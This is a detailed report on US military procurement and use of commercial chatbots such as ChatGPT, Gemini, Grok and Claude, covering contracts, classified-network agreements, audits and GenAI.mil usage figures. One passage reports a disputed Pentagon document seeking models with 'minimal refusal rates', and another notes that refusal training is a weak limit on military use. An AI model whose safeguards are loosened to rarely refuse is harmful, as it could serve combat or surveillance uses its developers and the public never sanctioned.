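# General-purpose chatbots in the military: procurement, oversight and the limits of "non-combat" use

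## What are these chatbots, and how did armed forces come to use them?

A general-purpose model is a large AI model trained to handle many tasks, including writing, summarising, analysis, coding and answering questions. Most people use such models through a chatbot, a conversation window that passes their requests to the model and often includes file upload and search. The best-known chatbots are ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Since 2025 armed forces have bought access to the same models that the public uses, first for office work and then for classified networks. The United States is the best-documented case, because most of the contracts, court rulings and audits on record are American.

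One way to limit military use of these tools is to allow only "non-combat" work, roughly paperwork, health care, training and supply. It is unclear whether anyone can define, keep to and verify that limit. Someone has to decide whether summarising an intercepted radio message is office work or a step towards an attack. Staff then have to stay within the limit while using a chatbot that can do both kinds of work. Someone other than the user also has to be able to check that they did, perhaps on a secret network that the supplier's engineers aren't allowed to enter.

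### How one model does many jobs

The chatbots run on large language models. A developer trains such a model on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model is good at estimating the probability of each fragment that might come next in a passage. To produce an answer, the software picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. The developer also trains the model further on examples of requests and good responses so that it follows instructions.

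Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, wrote in the Department of Defense's *Establishment of CDAO Generative AI and Large Language Models Task Force* (2023) that the models generate content with a detail and "apparent coherence" that once required a human author. The word "apparent" is apt because, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) explained, developers optimise these models for coherence more than for a grasp of fact, so the models also produce fluent falsehoods, known as hallucinations.

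The model behind a chatbot is not tied to one subject. A clerk can paste in a soldier's dates and the leave regulation and ask for a completed leave request. An analyst can paste in the transcript of an intercepted message and ask who is moving where and when. In both cases, the software receives text and continues it with other text that is shorter or arranged differently. Engineers don't have to build a separate module for each task, because the user's request sets the task.

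Giving the model military material takes little extra work, because the model doesn't have to be retrained. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), on a trial chatbot described below, lists a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the request before the model answers. The same model can therefore use a maintenance manual for one question and an intelligence archive for the next.

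An agent is a model that a developer has connected to tools so that it can carry out several steps without a new request for each. With a chatbot, a clerk reads the draft leave form and copies it into the personnel system. An agent could look up the soldier's leave balance, fill in the form and submit it. A clerk who reads each draft can catch the model's mistakes, though a bored clerk may miss some, and using an agent removes some of these checks.

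Earlier military AI systems each did one job. Project Maven, which the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the present administration calls the Department of War) started in April 2017, initially used image recognition to find objects in drone footage. People had labelled 150,000 images by hand by that December, and engineers used the labels to train software to recognise similar objects in new footage. The software could not draft letters, so the Pentagon did not need a policy against using it for that. Using it for another task would have required new labels and more training.

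Maven's narrowness made its purpose clear, but did not make it harmless, since finding objects in drone footage is close to finding targets. A general-purpose model has no such narrow purpose, so any restriction has to come from the contract, the rules that staff work under, the network the model runs on, or training that makes the model refuse certain requests. Refusal has a weakness here, because it is seldom clear from a request to summarise a document what the summary is for.

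### Networks and the data they carry

US military staff work on separate networks according to how sensitive the information is. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set* describes NIPRNet as the military's unclassified internet. SIPRNet carries information up to secret, and top-secret material moves on networks above that. A chatbot on one network is not automatically available on the next. The Army, for example, first offered a commercial language-model service for unclassified work and then planned to extend it to SIPRNet "and higher networks", according to its article *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace*, which the language-model service drafted.

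Controlled unclassified information is government information that is not classified but that rules require staff to protect, such as personnel records or technical data about a weapon. Much military business involves such information, so a chatbot that cannot accept it is of limited use even to a clerk.

The Pentagon assigns cloud services an Impact Level, which sets how sensitive the data they handle can be. Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information and level 6 covers secret information. A system also needs an authority to operate, which is an official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running it. When the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, its web service for commercial chatbots, in December 2025, the first model available was a version of Google's Gemini cleared for level 5, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, published by the Pentagon's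 own news service.

These grades all concern data protection. They limit what information a user may enter, but not what the answer is used for. A level 5 approval covers both a unit's housing records and a weapon's technical drawings, and a secret network carries both routine administration and war plans. Whether a system is classified is therefore a poor guide to whether it is used for combat.

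### How suppliers loosened their bans

Google faced the question of military AI work before these chatbots existed. Its employees objected to the company's work on Maven, and in June 2018 it confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. According to *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*, an Associated Press report published by CBS News, Pichai said Google would keep working with the military on noncombat applications, such as veterans' health care and search and rescue. These examples are easy to classify as noncombat, although military search and rescue can include recovering downed aircrew under fire.

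OpenAI's ban looked broader. Until 10 January 2024, the company prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". On that day it published a rewritten policy that dropped "military and warfare" but still prohibited using the service to harm oneself or others, for example by developing or using weapons. OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that the rule against weapons, injury and destruction of property also applied to the military. The company was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and a spokesperson quoted by Army Technology said it had been unclear whether the old ban on "military" uses allowed such work.

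That defence has some merit. The old ban appeared under a heading about physical harm, so a reader could take it to forbid every military use, even help with a soldier's travel claim, or only the dangerous ones. The Intercept also found signs, in custom ChatGPT bots, that US military personnel were already using the technology to speed up paperwork. It had reported a year earlier that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban against the Pentagon.

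Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of machine-learning systems, criticized the new wording for relying on legality, since much of warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, rejected the idea that a company could supply the systems around a weapon and claim no part in its use. She sees a weapon as part of a larger arrangement that includes command and control. If she is right, a ban on weapons alone would still let a company supply most of the systems used in war, most of which run on text.

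Meta prohibits military use of its Llama models but has made an exception for some US agencies and defence contractors. On 4 November 2024 it opened the models to more than a dozen of them, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Opens Llama AI Models to US Defense Agencies, Contractors* (2024). Its *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3 still lists "Military, warfare" among the prohibited activities that carry a risk of death or bodily harm, so ordinary developers remain barred from military use.

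Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, made the case for the exception in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. He argued that other countries, including China, were building their own open models, and that it was better for the global standard to be American. His examples included software that condenses aircraft maintenance documents for technicians and, much closer to combat, a version of Llama that the firm Scale AI was adapting for planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities.

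Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also made exceptions to its general rules for certain kinds of task. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government* (2024) describes contract terms that let selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, including early warning of military activity. The company's general prohibitions, including those on designing or using weapons and on malicious cyber operations, stayed in force.

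On 4 February 2025, Google revised its AI principles and removed its own pledges on weapons and surveillance (AFP, *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, Fortune, 2025). In the post announcing the change, *Responsible AI*, the company argued that democracies should lead in AI and that firms sharing their values should help to support national security. It promised to weigh whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks, and to consider whether the work needs custom research or relies on "general purpose, widely-available technology". A chatbot sold to everybody is plainly the latter, but Google did not say whether that counts for or against a project.

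The deletion may have changed less for chatbots than the headlines implied. The old clause, which Quartz quotes, covered weapons and other technologies defined by their "principal purpose or implementation". A general-purpose model has no principal purpose, so the clause could have applied to it only through "implementation", meaning how a particular customer used it. The loss of the surveillance pledge may have mattered more, because that pledge covered gathering or using information, which language models do well.

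### The first American trials

On 10 August 2023, while OpenAI's ban was still in place, Hicks created Task Force Lima inside the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads the department's AI adoption and policy. She asked the group to evaluate and monitor generative AI across the department. That November, she said that most generative AI products were not yet mature enough to comply with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

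Two of the armed services meanwhile built their own chatbots. The U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* says the Army began developing CamoGPT in autumn 2023, first deployed it in spring 2024 and reached 75,000 users, but DefenseScoop (2026) says prototyping began in 2024. The Air Force launched NIPRGPT as an experiment on 10 June 2024, according to CSIAC's *U.S. Department of the Air Force Launches NIPRGPT* (2024), a release carried by a Pentagon information centre. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Department of the Air Force launches NIPRGPT* said anyone with a military identity card could use it for correspondence, background papers and code. It drew 80,000 users in three months and 700,000 by the time it closed. Those are large numbers for an experiment, but they don't show how often people returned to it.

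The Army stated that CamoGPT could process classified data on SIPRNet as well as unclassified data on NIPRNet. Marines also had access. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Communicating the Availability of Authorized NIPR and SIPR LLM Capabilities* announced two authorised chatbots, including CamoGPT, and warned that both were experimental and could give entirely wrong answers. It made users responsible for sufficient human review before relying on any output.

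In December 2024 the task force delivered its findings, which the Pentagon published as the Department of Defense's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024). It saw widespread opportunities for "operational and administrative applications", a phrase that put the two kinds of work side by side from the start. It also listed the obstacles:

- hallucinations, and answers that nobody can explain
- security vulnerabilities
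- limited methods for testing and evaluation
- too little computing power, even for the most advanced pilots

The task force advised the Pentagon to rely on commercial products and to do its own research only where these fell short. It recommended that it be dissolved and that the CDAO lead the remaining work. In the meantime, it wanted the department to expand NIPRGPT and CamoGPT quickly so that curious staff would not paste sensitive material into public chatbots.

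Four months later, on 17 April 2025, the Army blocked one of the two, NIPRGPT, for everyone on its networks. It cited cybersecurity and data governance, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The Air Force maintained that its chatbot had a valid authority to operate. The two positions were compatible because one service's approval did not oblige another to accept the risk. The task force had foreseen this problem and urged approvals that would apply across the whole department.

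Some users were already considering uses beyond correspondence. *Enhancing Military Operational Effectiveness through the Integration of CAMO and NIPR GPT* (Pharathikoune, 2025) offered guidance on using both chatbots in military planning and operations. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects and circulates practical advice for soldiers, published the article. It is evidence of what part of the Army wanted from the tools in March 2025, but it does not establish that units planned real operations with them.

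The Air Force closed NIPRGPT on 31 December 2025 to make way for GenAI.mil, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* reported, while the Army kept CamoGPT for administrative and operational tasks. By then the Pentagon had signed contracts with the large AI companies, and commercial models were in use well above the unclassified level. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US agencies that handle classified information. The company said agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using the models, and that it expected them to be used for intelligence analysis, threat assessment, strategic planning and operational support (Washington Times, 2025).

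## How do armed forces buy access to the models?

Armed forces that want a chatbot usually pay for access to a model that the developer or another company runs and updates. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the US Congress's audit office, found that most of the federal AI contracts and agreements it studied in depth were for services rather than products. Officials who manage some of the more sophisticated systems told the auditors that a vendor's service affects the results more than the quality of its algorithms does.

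In the United States, military users get access to the models mainly through an ordinary contract, an other transaction agreement, an enterprise licence, or another contractor's software. The choice affects who negotiates the terms and who can find out later what staff did with the model.

### Four routes to the same model

An ordinary contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most US government purchases. The agency defines its needs, invites and compares offers, signs with the winner and oversees the work. It may pay a fixed price if it can describe its needs exactly, or reimburse the company's costs if it can't. The regulation includes many standard terms, such as clauses that help the government examine those costs. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) told GAO that such a contract can take two years to award, by which point a language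 model is several versions out of date.

The rulebook also limits a supplier's freedom to stop work. Its standard disputes clause obliges a contractor to keep working while a dispute with the government is unresolved, as Trope points out in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*. He applies this to Google's original Maven contract, which isn't public. If the contract followed the defence version of the rules, Google had no right to stop work when its employees protested. Stopping would also have damaged the performance record that officials consult when they choose contractors. Google could still turn down a renewal, as it did in 2018.

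Other transaction agreements are exempt from most federal contracting rules. Congress lets the Pentagon use them for research, prototypes and follow-on production. The CDAO can sign one directly with a developer, and the two sides have more freedom to negotiate intellectual property rights and can avoid the government's special cost-accounting requirements. That appeals to companies that have never worked for the military. But the agreements don't always include the usual protections, so officials have to decide which ones to add. GAO had found in earlier work that these agreements carry a risk of less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts.

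The Air Force used another kind of arrangement, a partnership intermediary agreement, for its trial chatbot, NIPRGPT. Under such an agreement, a non-profit helps the government bring in technology from industry and universities. The Air Force's partner was the Wright Brothers Institute, through which it also bought expert help in assessing what the technology could do.

An enterprise licence gives a whole organisation the right to use a standard product. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys common goods for the rest of the federal government, agrees prices with vendors in advance, and other agencies order from its catalogue. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that federal agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency. It also reported government-wide agreements with Anthropic and Google the same month. A dollar cannot cover the cost of running the service, so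 an agency that builds its work around it has to plan for an unknown later price.

Ordering from a catalogue is quick, but the agency has less say over the terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told GAO that it used an existing contract for a planning tool because it would have missed its deadlines with a new one, and that it then could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. GSA had more control over USAi, its own platform offering several companies' models, and wrote contract language that limits vendors' access to the conversations. This protects government data but makes it harder for vendors to notice misuse.

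Armed forces can also get a model through another contractor's software. The Pentagon then deals with the software company, which has its own arrangement with the model's developer. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Palantir, a data-analysis company with approval for classified work, integrated Claude in this way. A cloud company such as Amazon Web Services can also act as an intermediary by hosting developers' models on servers that the government has already approved.

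By July 2025 the CDAO was using such platforms widely. According to CDAO (2025), the Joint Staff, the secretary's office and the combatant commands that direct US operations had access to several models through an Army service that runs on Ask Sage's software. The rest of the department could use models embedded in its data platforms, including Advana, an analytics system, and Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence data for commanders and supports targeting. Someone using an embedded model may never open a chat window or know which company supplies it.

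The developer is likely to know even less about the user. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg News that he didn't know whether the company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike in Iran, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The military is better placed to know because it controls the network and the staff, but that helps only if it keeps records and somebody reads them.

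### The four agreements of 2025

In June 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with OpenAI to develop prototypes. The next month it signed similar ones with Anthropic, Google and xAI, the developer of Grok. All four are other transaction agreements, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The xAI award is hard to find in the official record because it isn't listed under the company's name. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists awards to Anthropic, Google's public-sector arm and "AIQ Phase LLC" of San Francisco. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office named four companies and OpenAI already had its own notice, so the AIQ Phase award must be xAI's.

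A ceiling is the most the government may pay under an agreement, not a promise to spend that amount. An obligation is the money it has legally committed. At signing, the obligation for each of the three July awards was $1,999,998, or about 1 per cent of the ceiling. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that OpenAI's was also just under $2 million. The Pentagon had therefore announced agreements worth up to $800 million but committed less than $8 million.

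Public information about the value and length of these agreements is inconsistent. HigherGov, a commercial database of government contracts, lists OpenAI's agreement as worth up to $1,999,999 but also reproduces the notice that values it at $200 million. The July notices estimated that work would finish in July 2026, but Anthropic described its own agreement as lasting two years.

OpenAI also had a smaller military deal that attracted almost no attention. In October 2025 US Cyber Command, which conducts military operations in computer networks, signed a one-year agreement with the company for "AI platform training" and obligated $3.5 million, according to HigherGov. Poulson noted in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that this was about 75 per cent more than the CDAO had obligated under its "$200 million" agreement, and that the public had to log in to a government site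 to see the record. He also found two fictitious $1 subcontracts to OpenAI in official databases, which a security researcher had planted to expose a flaw and had reported to the government. Any total for military AI spending drawn from such records is therefore rough.

The difference between a contract's ceiling and the money obligated under it could soon have legal effects. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. Companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to tell the department how secure their models are and who has access to them, and report incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours. All four 2025 agreements would meet the threshold if "worth" means the ceiling, but none would if it means money obligated at signing.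 The bill would give the Pentagon more information about its suppliers, but it wouldn't give the suppliers or the public information about what the Pentagon does with the models.

### What the agreements cover

Each award notice described prototypes for both "warfighting" and "enterprise" (the Pentagon's word for its internal business). The notices did not divide the money between the two. The CDAO's announcement also included intelligence. However staff later used the chatbots on unclassified networks, the Pentagon was paying the same companies under the same agreements to develop tools for combat.

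The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of the contract papers, many heavily redacted, by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records. They show that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making" across the armed forces. The planned uses included logistics, intelligence and automated decision-making.

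Under the agreements, the Pentagon could also give the companies test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would advise on the department's AI strategy and brief officials on how current models perform and how future ones are likely to develop. All four would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. Google would also brief it on how adversaries use AI. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in warfare, told The Intercept that the papers appeared to be the first to describe this collaboration explicitly. In her view, they also showed that the companies were more closely involved in military AI development than people had understood.

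Another task was "risk forecasting", in which the companies predict dangers that their own future models might pose. The contracts justify this on the grounds that the companies know what is coming next, and they do know more about their unreleased models than any outsider. Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticised OpenAI's change of policy in 2024, saw a conflict of interest. She argued that such forecasts have so far offered little evidence and have stressed risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race, and that independent assessors should do the work. The Pentagon could use both company forecasts and independent assessments, since a developer's forecast is a useful warning but weak evidence that a product is safe.

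### From prototypes to classified networks

The Pentagon extended OpenAI's agreement to classified networks on 27 February 2026. The amended contract lets the company place engineers with military staff, including at combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings", to help them install and use the models. Having engineers on site gives OpenAI a better chance of learning how the military uses its models, but The Intercept could not establish what the engineers may inspect or report. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The papers for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements, which may have one.

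A dispute over an earlier version of the OpenAI amendment shows how hard it is to establish what the Pentagon has bought. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quoted a document describing special models for national security with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they would rarely turn down a request. OpenAI said the Pentagon had proposed this wording, the company had rejected it, and the signed contract did not contain it. The Pentagon agreed that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI.

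The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked "draft". A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew this hours later, and said days afterwards that it was not the final text. Neither the government nor OpenAI supplied the final text. Both signed a separate paper on 6 February which, in The Intercept's reading, recorded OpenAI's agreement to a version with the same number. The Intercept disclosed that it has a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's account may well be right, but outsiders can't check it because the government redacted the matching passage in the 27 February contract.

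On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon named the first seven that morning and added Oracle later in the day. SpaceX was on the list because it had absorbed xAI. Anthropic was not, because it was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of Claude.

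The War Department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, says the eight companies will deploy their products at Impact Level 6, for secret information, and at the higher Level 7. The uses named are combining data, giving staff a clearer picture of events, and helping them make decisions in "complex operational environments". The agreements allow "lawful operational use", and the release mentions no limit other than the law. It gives no prices, durations or contract forms. It also does not explain what each company will supply, which matters because their businesses differ. Nvidia is best known for chips, while Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle rent out computing as well as offering AI products.

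That July, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained in a letter to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, that Congress had received no further details either. She asked for the full terms, whether they were the same for all eight companies, and whether any company had received terms that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic. She also asked how the department had chosen the suppliers, and singled out Reflection, a start-up that had not yet released a model to the public. The choice may still have been sound, since the Pentagon may have tested an unreleased model, but outsiders cannot try it as they can ChatGPT or Gemini.

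### What the auditors found

GAO's review (GAO-26-107859) ran from October 2024 to April 2026 and looked at how agencies buy AI in general. The auditors chose 13 purchases: four at the Pentagon, four at the Department of Homeland Security, three at the VA and two at GSA. They read 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025 and interviewed the officials who managed them, as well as Department of Commerce officials about government-wide initiatives.

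GAO's sample covers different kinds of AI and contract, so it cannot show how common a problem is across government. Only one of the four Pentagon purchases in it, NIPRGPT, was a chatbot. The others were Maven; Linchpin, an Army project for shared AI infrastructure; and Cyclops, a targeting aid for a combat vehicle. GAO looked only briefly at the four big agreements of 2025, which came too late for close study. Most federal agencies must publish a list of their uses of AI, but the Pentagon does not have to, so the auditors worked with its officials to find purchases in a classified list of more than 200 AI activities.

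Officials at all five agencies said they were short of technical experts and struggled with data and intellectual property rights, slow buying procedures, the wording of requirements, testing, and cost.

Data rights include ownership of the information that goes into a system and permission to reuse what comes out. FEMA could not share a damage-assessment model's results with other federal and state bodies because it had not obtained the necessary rights when it signed the contract. Maven's managers at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, met lawyers and contracting staff for two days to discuss data rights, and said afterwards that they still needed more training.

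Buying quickly also caused problems for Maven. The Pentagon first funded it without well-defined requirements, to get the technology sooner and avoid slow procurement procedures. Officials later found that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliveries because the contracts had never specified them, and began to add performance measures before awarding the next contracts. The slower procedures exist partly to prevent such problems.

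Prices can be just as hard to judge in advance. The Army rejected a proposal for its combat vehicle that put the AI licence at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet. For USAi, GSA chose to pay by use rather than buy everyone a licence, because it expected most employees to use the service only lightly. That choice is relevant to any armed force giving chatbots to its whole staff, since a licence for each person costs the same whether or not they log in.

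GAO's main finding was that agencies were not systematically recording what they had learned. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office had told them to share tools and sample contract clauses through a GSA repository, but none of the four agencies' policies required staff to collect lessons. The VA, for instance, dropped a tool for detecting signs of suicidal thinking because the improvement did not justify the cost, and did not record the lessons for its other suicide-prevention purchases.

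GAO made essentially the same recommendation to all four agencies. Each should change its policies to require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, including useful contract clauses, and submit them to the repository. All four agreed. The change would not by itself give the Pentagon more technical experts or better data rights, but it could save a contracting officer from writing a clause from scratch on, say, access to user records.

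### Why the Pentagon buys several models

Armed forces have long had trouble when only one company could maintain what they had bought. Trope traces the problem to weapons such as the C-17 transport aircraft and the F-22 fighter, for which the US services lacked rights to some of the technical data they needed. Without that data, a service has to go back to the original maker for repairs and upgrades, at whatever price the maker asks. In August 2025 the Pentagon issued guidance on securing equivalent rights in AI systems.

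Such rights help less with a commercial chatbot, because the developer normally keeps the model and sells access to it. The buyer can't repair or upgrade the model and can only switch to another. To make switching practical, the buyer needs to own its documents, test questions and user records, and to connect the model to other software through interfaces that a rival model can also use. Some of the officials GAO interviewed also thought the government should prioritize owning its data over acquiring algorithms.

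In early 2026 Claude was the only model available on the Pentagon's classified systems, through Palantir, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were on unclassified ones, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). A dispute with one developer could therefore disrupt classified work throughout the department. The May agreements were partly a response to this risk, and the Pentagon's release promised an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". A senior GSA official also gave a commercial reason to avoid lock-in, comparing the present market to the early search engines and warning agencies not to commit to the equivalent of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves just before a Google overtakes it.

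Signing with several companies does not make their models interchangeable. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth told the CDAO to make the newest models available within 30 days of their public release and to treat this as a main criterion in buying. The memorandum also told programme managers to require interfaces that outside firms could use without the original contractor's help. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy officer's paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, contrasts the 30-day deadline with the time needed to authorise software on military networks, which is routinely three to six months or longer in all three services he studied. The memorandum created a board that can waive some requirements, but Courtney objects that the board deals with delays one at a time, after they arise. Until approvals are faster, a replacement model is useful in an emergency only if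 it is already authorised.

The eight suppliers are also not fully independent of one another. Nvidia has invested in Reflection, and other developers train and run their models on Nvidia's chips. A chip shortage could therefore affect several suppliers at once, even if the armed forces bought from more of Nvidia's customers.

Having more suppliers also strengthens the buyer in negotiations. Warren cited press reports that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections to "any lawful use", and accused the Pentagon of using other companies to remove the limits Anthropic wanted. The Pentagon said the agreements would give its forces long-term flexibility. Both can be true, because being able to replace any supplier also lets the Pentagon refuse that supplier's conditions.

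## What do staff do with the Pentagon's unclassified chatbots?

GenAI.mil is the main way US military staff use commercial chatbots on unclassified networks. It opened on 9 December 2025 with a pop-up on work computers that read "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that people in the office wondered whether an adversary had hacked their machines. Hegseth also called the service "a giant step toward mass AI adoption" in an email to staff, according to Joint Base San Antonio.

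### Three chatbots on one site

GenAI.mil launched with only one chatbot, Google's Gemini for Government. Staff can upload files and ask questions about them, search the web, run longer research tasks and return to earlier chats, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). The Pentagon claimed in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) that drawing on Google Search would "ensure outputs are reliable". Search gives the model current text to work from but can't ensure reliability, because a web page can be wrong and the model can misread a correct one. Some early users worried that Google results, which the system included by default, would make the answers worse, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*.

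Other models took much longer to arrive than officials had promised. The Pentagon signed an agreement for Grok that same December, according to its announcement, *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. In January 2026 Hegseth said Grok would go live later that month, Air University reported. It arrived on 31 August, the same day as ChatGPT Mil, OpenAI's version for GenAI.mil, which had been in preparation since February. Both waits were far longer than the 30-day target Hegseth set in January for new models.

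Preparing a chatbot for Pentagon staff is "arduous", a former defence official said in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Engineers have to find computing power, track users and their security conditions, gather data for the model and anticipate what people will ask. The model must also pass security testing. Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic ended a plan to add Claude as well.

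The three chatbots do many of the same things. ChatGPT Mil offers chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that users set up for particular jobs. Grok for Government has faster and slower reasoning modes and reusable "playbooks" for recording how an office does something. One defence official told Nextgov that Gemini was better for searching and ChatGPT for "text-based work". The Pentagon wants staff to have this kind of choice.

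Staff can also build agents without writing code, by describing a repeatable task in plain English in a tool called Agent Designer, according to the Defense Standardization Program's briefing *Demystifying GenAI.mil for Standards Research* (2026). By April 2026 staff had made about 100,000 agents, a senior official said. The CDAO's account of the service's first six months put the number at "hundreds of thousands", but in early July the CDAO's head, Cameron Stanley, was still saying "more than 100,000" (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Neither figure shows how many agents anyone uses more than once, or how many do more than follow saved instructions.

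### What staff may enter

The Pentagon has cleared all three chatbots for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5, and they run separately from the public versions. According to Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military*, OpenAI promises that what staff enter into ChatGPT Mil stays in the government environment and that it won't use the data to train its public or commercial models. The promise doesn't cover what the Pentagon does with the chats, such as how long it keeps them or who may read them.

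Navy guidance allows controlled unclassified information on GenAI.mil but adds a ban on personally identifiable information and protected health information, Military Times reported. Read strictly, the ban rules out a good deal of ordinary office work. Travel forms, one of the uses suggested for ChatGPT Mil, require the traveller's personal details. Award packages, which early users in the armed forces praised the service for drafting, describe a named person's career. Sailors can leave out personal details and add them by hand afterwards, but they must remember to do so every time. A green banner at the top of the site reminds users what they may share.

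These rules apply to what staff enter into a chatbot, but its answer can be more sensitive than any of the documents behind it. Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software, gave a hypothetical example at a conference in November 2026, which MeriTalk reported. A logistics office gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment records and deployment plans, all properly protected. Someone then asks which units are likely to have readiness problems in the next 60 days. The answer is a list of the force's weak points that none of the files contained. Broadcom has an interest in such worries, but the example requires no special technology.

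### How many people use it

The Pentagon usually reports unique users, counting each person once, however little they have used the service. The total passed one million within two months of launch, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. On 31 August 2026 the department put it at over 1.7 million, out of more than 3 million personnel, so more than half the workforce had tried a chatbot on the service.

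The most useful figure for regular use comes from James Mazol, deputy undersecretary of defense for research and engineering. He said on 22 September that about half a million of the 1.7 million people who had tried GenAI.mil were "power users" who seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (DefenseScoop, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, 2026). That would be about 30 per cent of those who had tried it and one in six of all staff. His figure was a spoken estimate, and he did not define "power user" or explain his method.

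The next day Stanley said that up to 2 million people a week were using the service, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Defense One's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) put the number higher still. Both weekly figures exceed Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the service, which is impossible if the counts are accurate and measure the same thing. Mazol's total may have been out of date, since officials had been quoting 1.7 million since early July. The two men may also have been counting different things, such as people and accounts. The 2 million figure isn't reliable until the Pentagon publishes its method, but it is a reason to think that Mazol's total was too low.

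Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was most likely counting everyone who had ever logged in when he said on 12 June 2026 that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) repeated this as 1.5 million daily users. Three weeks before Michael spoke, the Pentagon had reported 1.3 million users and a little over 57 million prompts since launch. That is about 44 prompts per person in five and a half months, or two a week, and roughly half a million prompts per working day across the department. Use was growing, so the rate in June was probably above this average, but 1.5 million daily users would have sent at least three times as many prompts, even at one each.

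The starting point for the growth is doubtful too. Michael, Mazol and Stanley all said that only about 80,000 people in the department had previously used generative AI, but Michael dated this to December 2025 and Mazol to the start of the second Trump administration. NIPRGPT alone had reached about that number three months after its launch in 2024, and had drawn 700,000 users by the time the Air Force closed it at the end of December. If the comparison is between people who had ever tried a military chatbot, GenAI.mil has more than doubled the number, which is a considerable increase but not a twentyfold one.

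Some of the growth also came from mandates. In a January 2026 memorandum, the Navy made GenAI.mil its mandatory generative AI service for controlled unclassified information and told its organisations, including the Marine Corps, to move to it by 30 April. By early February, every service except the Coast Guard had adopted it as its main AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. One approved service is easier to secure and train people on than several, but requiring it also means that a rising user count partly reflects staff losing their other tools.

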